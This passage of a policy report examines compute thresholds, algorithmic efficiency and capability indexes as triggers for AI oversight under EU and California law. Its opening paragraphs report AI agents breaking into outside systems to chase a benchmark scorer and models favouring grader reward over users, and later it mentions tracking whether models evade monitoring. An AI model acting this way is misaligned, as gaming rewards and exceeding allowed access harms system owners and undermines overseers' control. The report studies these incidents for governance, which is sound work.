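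A direct test for independent aims would be to tell agents that the score no longer counts while leaving outside systems within apparent reach. Agents that were only pursuing a score should stop trying to gain access, so continued attempts would need another explanation. Actions that serve no assigned task, or that continue after it ends, would be stronger evidence of independent aims, especially if a model hid them from its operators. Anthropic's widest search, of 481 million transcripts, found no further incidents as severe as the four, but it began with a check for signs of internet access, so it could have missed misconduct that stayed inside the company's network.

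Training records could show where the behaviour came from. Apollo reports that in its earlier work with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured what the grader rewards over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning progressed, which fits the agents' focus on the ExploitGym scorer. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs, but the rate did not rise during training, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause. Adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced the problem.

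The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers trace the worst ones back to the training that produced them. At OpenAI, METR had transcripts from a single week. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight-week investigation during which METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees can share confidential information.

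## Training compute and capability indexes as triggers for oversight

Hacking, automated research and the agents' break-ins all drew on broad skills. A government could therefore monitor models' general ability and step in once a model has enough of it, without first working out which danger the model poses. The European Union and California already do a version of this by regulating models based on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

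### What the laws require

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 51*, as reproduced by the European Commission, classifies such a model as posing systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

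*California SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model above that threshold, according to the National Law Review. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they must publish details of each model, including their risk assessments and whether the model reached any of the company's own risk thresholds. Developers that meet only the compute test publish a shorter summary. The state's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of critical safety incidents.

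### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts. For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is:

**operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The *Deep Ignorance* models each have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or roughly 1/440 of the European threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips about four months at 40 per cent of their top speed. A project that size is hard to start by accident or to hide from the company's accountants. A compute threshold also doesn't require anyone to agree on what counts as a dangerous answer.

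Compute thresholds also exempt small companies. Supporters of SB 53 told the California Legislature that the law would apply only to firms spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models.

### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there points out that the largest models may still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them. If any did, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer under California law. But the law requires transparency reports only for models above the 10²⁶ threshold, so a very capable model below it would not need one.

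The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a further claim by Kaplan that, as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Compute would still matter a great deal, but much of it would go into experiments and synthetic data, which a limit on single runs does not cover.

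The reason is *algorithmic efficiency*, which means that better methods and data let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly this happens. It put models on a single capability scale and looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with its own fixed recipe. Within a family, multiplying compute by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*) raised capability by 0.168 units on average. Leading models were gaining another 0.297 units a year that extra compute did not explain. Achieving that gain with compute alone would have taken exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 5.9, times as many operations, so the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

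If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time for a tenfold fall is:

**months = 12 × ln 10 / ln g**

With g at 6, the compute needed falls tenfold in 15.4 months, so training that took 10²⁶ operations would take under 10²⁵ after about 16 months. This period depends heavily on the estimate of g. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that training efficiency improves threefold a year.

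| Estimate | Yearly gain | Months for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7 times | 51 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | 3 times | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models only | 9 times | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues, top of range | 50 times | 7 |

The low end of Ho and colleagues' range is zero improvement, which would mean the threshold never goes out of date. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure, but three model families provide little basis for a precise figure.

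Small developers may benefit much less than large ones from efficiency gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. If that is right, a training-compute threshold near the frontier quickly stops indicating the same level of capability, even though a hobbyist's models improve slowly.

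Regulators could keep lowering the compute threshold, but whether they should depends on its purpose. To catch models that reach a fixed level of danger, such as being able to give a novice useful help with a known pathogen, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of six each year. Starting from 10²⁶, it would reach about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years and cover many more developers. A threshold meant to catch the leading models of the day might have to rise. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this second aim, and says the list of models may also change as society adapts. Under the Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and can raise or lower it.

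Training compute also does not measure how much a model improves when it reasons step by step. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b with step-by-step reasoning switched off and on. Switching it on raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from 33 to 77 per cent, although the training compute was the same in both settings.

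### One scale built from many benchmarks

The obvious alternative is to measure ability directly. Any single benchmark soon becomes too easy, so Ho and colleagues combined 38 of them. Their method treats each score as the result of a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D:

**score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope, α, controls how sharply scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues place GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 2, the models would score 39 per cent and 79 per cent respectively.

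Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models' scores link the tests. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the capability estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

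Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 and that an internal model from November scores 186.3. At 14 points a year, the gap is about six months of progress, so oversight triggered only by a model's release would come late.

A capability index score would be an awkward legal threshold, because whoever chose the benchmarks and test settings would partly decide which models crossed it. OpenAI's o3 scores 147 on Epoch's index and 149 on Anthropic's, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. Anthropic also tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at their public ones. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ because the statistical model determines the size of each point, so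 equal gaps in score don't necessarily mean equal increases in ability.

An index can also show that progress has sped up, but not reliably. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also indicated an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none. They recommend it as a prompt for further investigation, and its error rate is too high to justify using it for much more.

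### What Anthropic proposes

Kaplan wants to use a capability index alongside pretraining loss, the measure that OpenAI proposed for pacing development. He would keep loss as an early warning, since developers can measure it before the later stages of training. But a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scores 137 on Anthropic's index, and allowed o3, which scores 149.

Kaplan also thinks an index is harder to cheat on than loss. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so a developer could make that number look worse with almost no effect on sales. To lower its index score, the developer would have to sell a worse product or report false results. This argument is weaker for internal models, which have no customers. For those, Kaplan relies on embedded outside evaluators, who could test models before release.

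Anthropic argues for an index of general ability, but its proposal also includes more specific measures. It would track whether models can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved. It also suggests waiting some days before using a newly trained model for AI research, so that evaluators have time to test it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of how a company divides its computing power.

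### How closely dangerous skills follow general ability

If scores on a test for a dangerous skill rise and fall with general ability, a capability index may give most of the same information with less effort. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues addressed a related worry, that companies would present ordinary gains in ability as gains in safety. They calculated a general score for each model from a set of common benchmarks, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, but measures of social bias mostly did not. Accuracy on WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, rose strongly with general ability.

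Those were mostly exam questions and older models. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scale with METR's time horizons, which measure skills closer to those behind hacking and automated research. The scale accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent.

The Shanghai laboratory tested 18 models on general ability and on seven kinds of risk, and set a "yellow line" as an early warning for most of those risks. Most models crossed the line for persuasion, but none crossed it for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and deception, most models stayed below the line, and those that crossed it were reasoning models. A model from mid-2025 could therefore be past the warning point for one danger and short of it for another, and a general score would not have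 shown which.

General ability also came apart in the study's comparison of standard and reasoning models:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Qwen-2.5-32b (standard) | QwQ-32b (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 83.3 | 83.6 | 68.6 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 53.3 | 86.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
| Multi-step tasks with tools (GAIA) | 20.0 | 50.3 | 13.3 | 8.5 |

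DeepSeek's reasoning model scored no higher on the knowledge test than the standard one but completed far more of the multi-step tasks. Alibaba's QwQ-32b was much better at mathematics and slightly worse with tools. Across the 21 model settings in the study, the correlation between knowledge and tool-use scores is 0.70, so each accounts for only about half the variation in the other. An index built mainly from exam questions could miss a large rise in the skills that matter most for agents.

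Irregular found similar unevenness in GPT-6 Astra, which had improved at breaking into systems but not at avoiding detection. More capable models may even be less inclined to misbehave. Kaplan published misaligned behaviour scores for four recent Claude models, with lower scores being better. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest pretrained base, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest. He calls the result preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

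### What a high correlation can show

Suppose general ability and a dangerous skill have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, both follow a bell curve, and the danger point lies one standard deviation above the average skill. A model of average general ability then has about a 1 per cent chance of being past that point. With a correlation of 0.7, the chance is about 8 per cent. A high correlation is therefore a good reason to test models with high general scores more thoroughly and ordinary models with low scores less.

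A capability index is much less useful for comparing the leading models with one another. If their general scores vary only a quarter as much as those of all models, a correlation of 0.9 across all models falls to about 0.46 among the leading ones. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models scored within 0.2 units of each other, which is less than half a year's progress.

A general capability score also does not show which pathway to harm has become easier. A ten-point jump might come from better coding, which could help a thief find software flaws, or from better reading of laboratory photographs, which could help a novice fix a failing cell culture. These threats require largely different safeguards.

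The correlation also comes from ordinary models, so it is weak evidence about unusual ones. Evo 2, the genome model, would do badly on most of the benchmarks in an index because it cannot answer questions in English, but a regulator could not infer from that what it can do with a virus's genetic sequence. For a language model trained on filtered data, the general score overstates how much dangerous biology it knows, yet a low biology score would not prove it safe, since a user can supply the missing text. Specialised training can also break the correlation. GPT-5.6-Cyber carries out far more advanced hacking requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference has little to do with general ability.

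### Combining general and specific triggers

A general trigger takes little effort to apply, and it can apply before a model exists. California's threshold covers a developer as soon as training begins, whereas testing how much a model helps people with laboratory tasks requires a finished model and perhaps months of work with volunteers. General triggers can also cover dangers that nobody has listed. No regulator had a threshold for undiscovered weaknesses in cryptography, but any model able to find them would probably score highly on a broad capability index.

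A trigger based on a specific dangerous capability tracks the harm more closely than one based on training compute or a general capability index. It can spare a large model that excels at translation from oversight meant for models that could help build weapons, and it can cover a small biology model that was cheap to train. But someone has to think of each danger, build a test for it, and replace the test when it becomes too easy for newer models. Developers have struggled to do this for their own thresholds, and a legislature would be slower.

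European law already combines a compute threshold with other criteria. The threshold creates a presumption that developers can contest, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the factors it must consider, including the model's size, training data and compute. These provisions make the threshold's errors easier to correct, provided the Commission identifies the right models.

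California law uses compute and revenue to decide which companies must report, then requires them to state which risk thresholds they use and whether a model has reached them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. A rough trigger is adequate for that purpose, because covering a harmless model mostly just adds paperwork. A rule that could block a release would need a more precise trigger.

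Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give the US government that power. It proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Outside evaluators would then review the company's evidence on biology, hacking, loss of control and automated research. The spending test will go out of date more slowly than a limit on single training runs, since efficient companies still spend heavily on experiments. But a company must meet both the compute threshold and one of the financial tests, so a rich developer could still avoid review by training below 10²⁵. On the central estimate of efficiency, that would be enough compute to match today's 10²⁶ models by the spring of 2028. Covering companies that meet either the compute threshold or a financial test would close this gap,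 but it would also include some large companies whose models are unremarkable.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, instead define frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold for size or compute. That definition can't go out of date, but if a law used it, a company could not tell from it whether the law would cover a planned model. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to redefine whom SB 53 covers.
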